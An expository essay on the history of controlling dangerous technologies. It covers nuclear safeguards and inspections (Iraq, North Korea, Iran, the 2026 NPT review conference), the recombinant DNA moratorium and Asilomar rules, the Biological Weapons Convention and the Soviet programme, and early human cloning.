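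The agency therefore supplements its accounts with other measures. Inspectors check the pipework against the designs while the plant is being built, because radiation later makes much of it inaccessible. Once the plant is operating, they can stay on site continuously, monitor tank levels, seal stored material, and put cameras and radiation monitors on the routes by which plutonium could leave. They use the accounts to check that all the material is still there, and these measures to detect any removal. The two methods fail for different reasons, so they are much stronger together than either is alone, but nobody can reliably quantify their combined strength.

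*IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), from the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas, argued that the International Atomic Energy Agency still could not confidently detect, in time, the removal of many bombs' worth of material from fuel plants. It urged governments to stop the spread of enrichment and plutonium separation. Cameras also cannot stop a government that owns a plant from expelling the inspectors and keeping the plutonium.

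### Four test cases

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear arsenal and then given all of it up. It secretly made six bombs from uranium it had enriched itself, and took them apart before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The security reasons for the bombs had faded as Cuban troops left Angola and the Soviet Union weakened, and the white government was preparing to hand over power. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993. Inspectors had to establish that no material was missing from a programme that outsiders had never monitored, which was possible only because the government cooperated. They used years of plant records to estimate how much uranium the country had enriched, and found no reason to think that it had kept any back.

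Iraq was a member of the treaty, and inspectors visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha about twice a year. They reported, correctly, that none of the declared material had gone missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. Iraq had also started a crash effort to make one bomb from the safeguarded fuel of its research reactors. Inspectors found all of that fuel in place in November 1990, and the war began before Iraq could use it. The Additional Protocol was created because inspectors had checked only the places Iraq had declared.

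Inspectors did catch North Korea. It declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The International Atomic Energy Agency's analysis of samples indicated several occasions, and in February 1993 the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production until late 2002, when the deal collapsed over an American accusation that it was secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it left the treaty, claiming that only one day of its earlier notice period remained, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. Its neighbours and the Security Council had years of warning but found no response they were willing to carry out.

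### Iran

Iran joined the treaty at the start, but its enrichment plant at Natanz stayed secret until an exile group revealed it in 2002. A 2015 agreement capped Iran's enrichment and gave inspectors unusually wide access. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran then broke the limits one by one, and from 2021 it enriched some uranium to 60%.

Enriching uranium from 60% to the 90% typical of weapons takes very little work, because most of the uranium-238 has already been removed. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 60% contains only two for every three. The IAEA estimated that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

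On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and the same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026.

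Inspectors have not been back to any of the bombed sites. In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, still expected an interim memorandum between Washington and Tehran to lead to visits, as Pandey reported in *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (2026). By November the agency did not know where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to a confidential report described in Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran* (2026). On 18 November Grossi told reporters in Vienna that he could not say where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي: لا نعرف أين مواد إيران النووية* (2026) adds that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, and that Iran now made their return conditional on a wider political settlement. A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said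 the agency probably wanted to see the damaged sites to judge how well American weapons had worked.

For years the agency reported Iran's stock of enriched uranium in kilograms, but since the attacks it has not known how much there is. They may have set back Iran's work on its plants by years, but they also left uranium enriched almost to weapons grade, enough for about ten bombs, where inspectors cannot check it. Whether the attacks were worthwhile depends largely on whether Iran can still reach that uranium and has working centrifuges to enrich it further, which no outsider can tell.

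### Why nine states and not twenty-five

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. Six more countries have built the weapons since: China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa gave its weapons up, which leaves nine. Kennedy was describing a possibility while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so the gap between 25 and nine is not a straightforward measure of success. Nine is still surprisingly few, given how many countries have since acquired the industry to build a bomb.

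Cost does not explain well which countries have built nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea were poor when they built theirs, while Germany, Japan and Canada could have afforded them at any time in the past sixty years. But cost does slow a programme, which gives others time to notice and object.

Many countries did not want the bomb enough to build it. Most of them have no enemy that it would deter. Sweden studied a weapon seriously but dropped the idea in the 1960s, partly because its armed forces wanted the money for other things. Rivalry drove Argentina and Brazil to run secret enrichment programmes under military governments, but they later gave up that rivalry. They now inspect each other through a joint agency and also accept IAEA inspections (Hiroshima for Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2024*, 2024).

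Alliances reduced the demand for nuclear weapons among countries with dangerous enemies. West Germany, Japan and South Korea faced nuclear-armed neighbours but had American protection. That protection also gave the United States leverage. South Korea began a weapons programme in the 1970s and gave it up when the United States made clear that the alliance was at stake. Britain and France were also American allies, but they built bombs because they doubted that the United States would always risk its own cities for theirs.

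Of all the countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons, while India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and have them. This contrast partly reflects which countries chose to join, since those that meant to build bombs had good reason not to sign. Better evidence comes from the archives. Vaynman and Volpe describe West German officials in 1967 who worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but who also saw that inspection would let Moscow confirm that Bonn had no secret bomb programme, giving Moscow less reason to attack. A country can more easily go without the bomb if it can check that its rivals are doing the same.

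Coercion has had the most mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq's secret programme grew afterwards, until the country's defeat in 1991 ended it. Libya gave up its equipment in 2003 after years of sanctions, and in 2011 rebels overthrew its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, with NATO's help. Nobody has attacked North Korea since it acquired the bomb. These outcomes are unlikely to encourage other governments to disarm.

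Weak demand and alliances probably explain why most non-nuclear countries, including many rich ones, have not built nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the threat of punishment matter for the smaller group with both a motive and the means. The scarcity of fissile material helps in all cases by making weapons programmes harder to hide. Most of these causes were present at once, so the evidence does not allow their effects to be separated more exactly.

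### Why states let the inspectors in

Governments guard their military secrets, yet nearly all of them have agreed to intrusive nuclear inspections. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the technology itself. Nearly every weapon relies on technology that also has civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot determine whether arms control works. They think it depends on two other features of the technology.

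Two features of a technology affect how hard it is to limit its military use through inspections. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, judging by the physical object, the way a country develops and deploys it, and how fast a civilian version can be converted. If the two uses look alike, other countries need closer inspection to detect cheating. The second, called integration, is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. If it is used everywhere, an inspector who comes to check one thing will see much else, so the host has more to lose by allowing inspection.

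| | Narrow range of uses | Used throughout the military or economy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties, with a choice of ways to verify them | Warships, aircraft, artillery: treaties that limit inspection or rely on intelligence |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: no treaty limiting them |

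Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear facilities are also separate from most of a country's other military activities. Someone who inspects a country's reactors learns little about its tanks or aircraft, so governments could let inspectors in without revealing much about their other weapons.

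Changes in a technology can make arms control easier or harder. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States demanded inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos while space rockets flew from large, well-known launch centres. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limits. Anti-satellite weapons became harder to control. Three attempts to ban them failed once armies had come to depend on satellites and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to wreck it.

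The paper covers 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 episodes. It counts 23 as strong support for the theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. These totals overstate the support a little. The authors coded the episodes themselves, knowing how each had ended. They also count the absence of any treaty on motor vehicles as strong support, though it is hard to see why governments would have wanted one. In the category that contains nuclear technology, both the failed missile freeze and the successful NPT count as support, so the theory rules out very little in that category. The missile and satellite histories are more persuasive than the totals, because the countries stayed the same while the technology changed.

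Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that inspections could help an enemy target nuclear plants, but consider this a minor risk because inspections reveal little about a country's other forces. Their argument is weaker for Iran, where the risk is large because its enemies have already bombed its nuclear plants twice. Gharibabadi's complaint about American weapons is an objection of this kind, whether or not he believes it.

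They also apply the theory to artificial intelligence. They expect its military and civilian uses to be hard to tell apart and the technology to be used everywhere, which is the worst combination for a treaty. They suggest that governments limit how others use such technologies rather than whether they possess them, but admit that this catches a violation only after the damage is done.

### The 2026 review conference

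Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review how well the treaty is working and to try to agree, by consensus, on a final document. They last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The latest conference, a four-week meeting in New York attended by diplomats from 130 states, ended on 22 May 2026 without one.

The president of the 2026 NPT Review Conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the eight-page draft forward for adoption because he saw there was no consensus. He said a very important reason was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats who spoke anonymously for Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on keeping a reference to Iran. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal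 of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded plants. Negotiators had already cut much else to win agreement. By the last day, the text no longer mentioned North Korea's nuclear programme or called on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each failed over a single regional dispute, and concludes that these meetings should not centre on such disputes. He is right about the pattern, since the 2015 conference failed over a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction and the 2022 conference over a Ukrainian power station under Russian occupation. But Viet said that other parts of the 2026 text were in difficulty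 too. The nuclear powers' promise to negotiate on disarmament is also becoming less credible, because the two largest arsenals no longer have limits and China's is growing.

Viet called a third failure to agree on a document "disastrous". It has no legal effect, because members made the treaty permanent in 1995 and the IAEA inspects each country under a separate agreement. A country's withdrawal from the treaty would do more damage. Some Iranian politicians are calling for Iran to withdraw, which Grossi says would be a sovereign decision but not a wise one. If Iran gave notice, its legal duty to account for the missing uranium would end three months later.

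## Genetic engineering and biological weapons, 1971–1992

Biology has no scarce material like uranium for inspectors to track, but in the 1970s scientists and governments tried to control its dangers. Molecular biologists halted some of their own experiments, debated the risks with reporters present and drew up safety rules. Governments signed a treaty banning biological weapons but did not assign anyone to check compliance.

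### The experiment that Berg's laboratory abandoned

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to study SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in newborn laboratory rodents, to learn how tumours begin. Janet Mertz, who joined his laboratory as a graduate student in December 1970, planned to splice the virus's DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

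In June 1971 Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor, a research centre in New York State. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was appalled. He thought the engineered bacteria might infect someone and spread a cancer-causing gene through the population, and he urged Berg to stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, but suspended the work that winter. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says Berg had never planned to put the hybrid DNA into bacteria, but Yi's reconstruction of Mertz's project in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) shows that the project depended on it.

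The danger was uncertain even then. Millions of people had received SV40 in contaminated early polio vaccines in the 1950s, with no sign of harm by 1977, according to Singer's *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). But nobody had ever put the virus's genes into a gut bacterium.

Berg gave up the chance to be first, but the field moved ahead as others did similar experiments with less worrying DNA. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found a much simpler way to join DNA from any two sources. Mertz used it to make the SV40 hybrid, which she then destroyed. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used the method to put new combinations of antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*. By October they and John Morrow, one of Berg's students, had copied frog DNA in bacteria.

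### The pause of 1974

Boyer described the resistance experiment at a conference in June 1973, and the scientists there voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them:

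- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Cohen and Boyer, who had the most to lose from a pause, both signed.

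Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal with the physicists' failed attempt in 1939 to keep fission results out of the journals. The National Library of Medicine says the biologists' moratorium was observed everywhere. It restricted scientists less than the physicists' plan would have, since they could publish whatever they found and continue most recombinant DNA work. No war was approaching, and the pause was due to be reviewed within months.

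### Asilomar

According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast in February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, but the organisers also invited lawyers, 16 journalists and scientists from companies such as Merck. The biologist and historian Cobb (2025) points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that few women attended, and nobody came from China or the poorer countries of the global South.

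The scientists disagreed sharply. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted everyone to get on with their work, and heckled that nobody could measure the risks. Others worried that bacteria released by accident would multiply. The most useful new idea was to weaken the bacteria as well as improve laboratory containment. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, offered to engineer a strain of *E. coli* that would die if it escaped, according to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*.

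Most participants agreed to resume the research under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that the strength of containment match the estimated risk. It called for strict standards at first, to be revised as evidence came in, because the estimates were largely guesswork. It also recommended postponing a few experiments, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

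The organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety. Charles Weiner, a historian of science quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), wrote that they excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and so dealt with "the means, not the ends". Biological weapons were also off the agenda, because a treaty seemed to have dealt with them. Money was off the agenda too, although Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Cobb argues that if the patent application had become public before the meeting, the scientists' self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich.

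### Strong rooms and weak bacteria

The NIH committee first met the day after the conference ended. NIH's June 1976 rules were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to its *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The rules banned six classes of experiment, including work with the genes for very powerful toxins and any deliberate release of an engineered organism. For all other experiments, they combined two scales of protection.

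Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4. P1 laboratories followed the ordinary good practice of a hospital laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for work that might throw droplets into the air. P3 laboratories kept the air pressure lower than outside so that air flowed in, not out. P4 laboratories had airlocks, showers and sealed cabinets that scientists reached into through built-in gloves.

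Biological containment had three levels, EK1 to EK3, named after K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. EK1 was the ordinary strain, which rarely settles in the human gut. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium or its plasmid until the inserted DNA had no more than one chance in 100 million of surviving outside the laboratory. They tested for survival of the DNA rather than the bacterium because a dying bacterium could pass its plasmid to a hardier one. EK3 systems also had to pass this test in animals.

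| Source of the unsorted DNA fragments | Laboratory | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates, including humans | P4, or P3 | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |

Experiments with primate DNA needed the strictest containment because that DNA was the most likely to contain viruses or genes that could act in people. A scientist who purified a single fragment and showed that it was harmless could drop one level on either containment scale.

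A laboratory accident might release a thousand bacteria. At the survival standard of one in 100 million, the chance that the inserted DNA survives in any of them is about one in 100,000. But a millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so spilling that much would leave about ten survivors, and spilling ten litres would leave about 100,000. NIH therefore had good reason to limit volume, and it barred cultures of more than ten litres where the DNA was known to make something harmful.

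Using both scales also made it less likely that one mistake would defeat every barrier. Leaving an airlock open, for example, would not make the bacteria any better at surviving outside the laboratory. But a worker could still defeat the biological barrier by picking up the wrong strain.

Curtiss's weakened strain, χ1776, took longer to make than he had expected. Bile and ultraviolet light killed it easily, and it needed a nutrient that is scarce outside the laboratory. By January 1977 NIH had certified it as an EK2 host. There was still no EK3 host, so anyone who wanted to work with unsorted human DNA had to use one of the few P4 laboratories.

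NIH enforced the rules through its grants, which paid for most of the research, and through safety committees at each university. The rules did not bind private companies, but most chose to follow them (Johnson, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, 1982). Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

Some cities acted on their own. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a citizens' board studied the problem. Its members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the work under the NIH rules, with a few extra restrictions.

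### How the rules loosened

By June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, had agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a dangerous microbe. Curtiss, who had supported the moratorium, came to agree about K-12 and asked NIH to relax the rules, according to the National Library of Medicine. In December 1978 NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted some altogether.

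The most direct test of Pollack's fear used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at NIH put the virus's DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. They chose polyoma because it infects mice so readily that even a small transfer from the bacteria should have left antibodies in the animals' blood. They worked under maximum containment at Fort Detrick in Maryland, which had been the centre of the American biological weapons programme until 1969.

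Live bacteria carrying one copy of the polyoma virus's DNA did not infect the mice. The DNA did infect mice when the scientists cut it back out of the plasmid and injected it, so copying in bacteria had not damaged it. Injecting a virus that infects bacteria and carried two copies of the DNA end to end also caused some infections, but far less readily than polyoma itself.

A companion study, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), tested the bare viral DNA. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than whole virus particles. Even so, injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less infected half the animals. Mice that swallowed at least a thousand times as much did not become infected.

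These results appeared in 1979, after NIH had made its first large cuts to its restrictions, so they did more to confirm the relaxation than to start it. They covered only one virus and one species of bacterium. But the scientists had picked something close to the worst case Pollack had described, and swallowing the bacteria did no harm.

NIH then revised the rules about every three months, usually to loosen them. By 1983 laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated harm, and Talbot concluded that scientists had initially overestimated the hazards. That record provides little evidence about the safety of the experiments NIH had banned, because hardly anyone had done them.

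### Was Asilomar a good model?

Scientists have often looked back to Asilomar when a new technique worried them, for instance when calling for a moratorium on editing embryos. Asilomar's supporters have a strong case. The scientists raised the alarm before anyone was hurt, and the general pause lasted only about seven months. The rules became looser as knowledge improved, which is unusual for safety rules. The benefits still arrived, including human insulin made in bacteria, which American regulators approved in 1982.

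Some critics think the rules were too strict, arguing that the moratorium and the costly laboratories wasted time and money because the danger proved slight. This is a weak criticism of the decision itself, because in 1975 nobody knew how K-12 would behave with foreign genes in it. A better criticism is that NIH could have run the decisive experiments sooner. The polyoma results came out more than seven years after Pollack's objection.

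Other critics think that the agenda was too narrow and that scientists should not have regulated themselves. Cobb writes that the participants accepted rules because they feared the government would impose harsher ones. The prospect of profit also soon made the rules harder to uphold. In 1977, a UCSF team racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The Cambridge board is good evidence for these critics, because its members had no stake in the research but were able to understand the risks and reach a sensible decision.

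The narrow agenda in 1975 also made agreement possible, as the broader fiftieth-anniversary meeting showed. In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to discuss biological weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms and public involvement. Rather than try to agree on one statement, they published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only about 30 participants. Some called for specific steps, such as a renewed rejection of biological weapons and a way to assess the environmental risks of engineered organisms. Two on the use of genetic engineering in conservation only set out the arguments on both sides. The participants did not debate editing human embryos, and hardly discussed experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

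Civil society groups objected during the meeting. According to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), they challenged its democratic legitimacy in an open statement and said that scientists must not be allowed to regulate themselves. Cobb drew a different lesson, that people need to debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality. The 1975 scientists were very nearly too late, because Boyer helped to found the biotechnology company Genentech the following year.

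### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention had seemed to settle the question of weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol already prohibited using germs in war but let countries make and keep them. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme. His advisers thought germ weapons unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and did not want poorer countries to see them as a cheap substitute. The Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, four weeks after Asilomar.

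Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types or in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up the equipment for delivering them, and had to destroy any existing stocks within nine months. The ban depends on purpose because the same organisms can be used for weapons or for peaceful work. For example, the Convention allows laboratories to keep the dangerous microbes they need to make vaccines.

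The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, although nuclear treaties did by then. The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors, and Western governments did not think biological weapons valuable enough to insist on inspection. Inspection would also have been very hard. The same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a country can destroy its stock before a visit and grow another from a small frozen sample. There is no equivalent of the eight kilograms of plutonium that nuclear inspectors look for. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Gromyko had insisted on keeping that veto during the atomic talks of 1946.

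### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, expanded its biological weapons programme almost as soon as it had signed. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading molecular biologist, persuaded the leadership that the country was falling behind in genetic engineering and that the new science had military uses. In the early 1970s the government set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines. Together with the military laboratories, it came to employ tens of thousands of people. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation to Asilomar were involved in the secret programme, and he calls the Convention "largely toothless".

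Many Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. They could point to one real breach, which a Senate committee exposed in public hearings in September 1975. The CIA had kept a small stock of toxins after Nixon ordered its destruction, but the stock was not part of a programme anywhere near the size of the Soviet one.

Anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in an outbreak that began in April 1979. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, took away hospital records. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city and in 1980 asked Moscow to explain, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to inspect the site. Soviet doctors were still presenting the meat story to American audiences in 1988, and they persuaded some respected scientists.

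Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk had secretly kept notes and tissue samples. In the early 1990s a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each victim had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line, a pattern that contaminated meat could not explain.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. Britain and the United States privately confronted the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited several sites. Their hosts said that all the work was for defence. The visitors did not believe them but found it hard to prove otherwise.

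In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty, ordered an end to it, and said that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits. The visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

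### Why openness worked for laboratories and not for states

Biologists at universities had little to gain from breaking the rules in secret. They wanted credit for their discoveries, which meant publishing them, and NIH recommended that papers describe the containment used. Rule-breakers would therefore have had to admit the violation or lie in their papers. After a UCSF team used an uncertified plasmid in its insulin work, it had to repeat the work with a certified one, and a journalist exposed the breach within months. NIH could also withdraw funding from violators.

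The Soviet government had a strong reason to hide its programme, because a secret weapon is most useful while rivals do not know about it. The government also controlled the press, the hospitals and the scientists' careers, and no foreign body could punish it. Openness at Asilomar helped it a little, because Soviet delegates could learn what Western laboratories were doing and reveal nothing in return.

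The two groups also feared different things. An escaped microbe would probably have infected laboratory staff first, so scientists and the public both wanted good containment. Soviet leaders feared falling behind the United States, and a promise that nobody could check did not reassure them. Secrecy also made Soviet laboratories less safe. Families in Sverdlovsk had no local safety committee like those American universities had to set up, and could not ask what the laboratory was doing.

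Control depended on whether outsiders could find out what an organisation was doing and penalise it. Scientists were not necessarily more trustworthy than governments. Stanford kept its patent application quiet, and the insulin race tempted academics to cut corners. Governments also differed in how well they could keep secrets, as the Senate hearings showed.

Inspectors might have made the Soviet programme harder to run, although the 1991 visits suggest they would have struggled to prove its purpose. Between 1995 and 2001, members of the Convention negotiated an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put American trade secrets and defensive research at risk.

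## Human cloning and why it has not happened, 1997 to today

Since 1997 several people have announced plans to clone a person, and a few have claimed success, but nobody has produced a verified clone. By contrast, the biologists who paused their gene-splicing experiments in 1974 resumed them within a year. Some people who want to stop the most advanced forms of AI see the absence of human cloning as evidence that humanity can reject a technology.

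### How Dolly was made

Almost every cell in an animal's body carries the same DNA, but an udder cell or a skin cell uses only part of it. The British biologist John Gurdon showed in the 1960s that the nucleus of a tadpole's gut cell, moved into a frog's egg, could still direct the growth of a whole animal. Nobody had done this with a cell from an adult mammal until a team at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh made a lamb called Dolly. Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997), in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, describe the method:

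1. They took cells from the udder of a six-year-old pregnant ewe and grew them in a dish.
2. For five days they cut the serum that feeds the cells to a twentieth of its usual level, so that the cells stopped dividing. They thought an egg could more easily reset the DNA of a resting cell.
3. They removed the DNA from unfertilised eggs of a different breed of sheep.
4. They fused each emptied egg with an udder cell, using pulses of electricity that also started the egg developing.
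5. They kept the embryos in the tied-off oviducts of sheep for six days, then moved the ones that had developed into surrogate mothers.

Dolly is often said to have taken 277 attempts, which is the number of eggs that fused with an udder cell. Only 29 grew into embryos fit to transfer. The team put these into 13 ewes, one of which became pregnant and gave birth in July 1996.

The team also cloned sheep from the cells of a fetus and an embryo, which worked somewhat better. Across all three kinds of cell, scans found 21 fetuses, and 62% of them died before birth, compared with about 6% after natural mating. One of the eight lambs born alive died within minutes.

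### The claim that cloning was inevitable

The team announced Dolly in February 1997, and public attention turned at once to human cloning. President Bill Clinton asked his bioethics commission for advice, barred the use of federal money to clone human beings, and urged private laboratories not to attempt it. Three months later, the commission found that trying to create a child this way was morally unacceptable "at this time", according to *The Threat of Human Cloning* (2015), a New Atlantis report that argues for banning all human cloning. The commission recommended a ban that would expire after three to five years, so that the country could reconsider. Clinton sent Congress a bill in June. By the following January, no member of either chamber had sponsored it, Lisa Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld.

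That month Richard Seed, a 69-year-old Chicago physicist who had worked in fertility research, announced he would clone a person before Congress could ban it. He told reporters he had picked four of six volunteer couples, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Announces Plans for the First Human Clone*. He would not name the couples or his doctors. He had no laboratory affiliation, and the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, reported that he also lacked money and a firm commitment from a physician. In Time's *Cloning's Kevorkian*, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan said Seed had the same chance of cloning a human "as my Uncle Morty". But a senior obstetrician who had worked with Seed thought if anyone could do it, someone like Seed would.

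Seed's best argument was that cloning was inevitable, whether or not he could do it himself. "If I don't do it, someone else will", he wrote in the magazine Wired in March 1998. Andy Grove, the head of the chip-maker Intel, made the same claim about technology in general that year: "Whatever can be done, will be done." He argued that if established companies held back, newcomers would go ahead, and if regulation stopped an industry, a new one would grow up outside it.

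In February 2001 Wired's cover predicted that someone would clone a human within 12 months. The president of Infigen, an animal-cloning company that closed in 2003 after losing a patent dispute, told the magazine's reporter that it had surely happened already because it was "too bloody easy". Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, quotes both claims in a 2024 essay on Wired's coverage of cloning.

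Karpf thinks these predictions rested on a false picture of science, in which a lone genius breaks the rules and everyone else has to adapt. A real attempt would take a whole team willing to deceive their university's ethics board and risk their careers on a procedure that had worked once in 277 tries with sheep. He also argues that calling a technology inevitable changes the question from whether to build it to when, so its promoters don't have to explain why anyone should want it. Seed's promotion of cloning fits this description.

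Karpf is less convincing when he gives much of the credit to public funding. He argues that investors will not pay for basic research while its outcome is very uncertain, so a government can steer science away from a goal by withholding money. But in 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe's work on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. They found private money, and the first IVF baby was born in 1978. The United States has a large fertility industry, although its government has paid for very little IVF research. Once IVF had begun to work, a lack of public money did not stop a treatment that many couples wanted.

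Grove claimed that whatever *can* be done will be done, but in 1998 nobody knew how to clone a person. Seed's failure therefore refutes Wired's timetable but is little evidence against Grove's general rule.

### Laws against cloning people, and the gaps in them

Stem cell research changed the politics of cloning within two years of Dolly. In November 1998 a team in Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue in the body. If scientists cloned an embryo from a patient's skin cell and took stem cells from it, the cells would match the patient, so the body should not reject them. This is called therapeutic or research cloning. It destroys the embryo after a few days, so no child results. But anyone who thinks an embryo has the moral standing of a person will object to it at least as strongly as to reproductive cloning.

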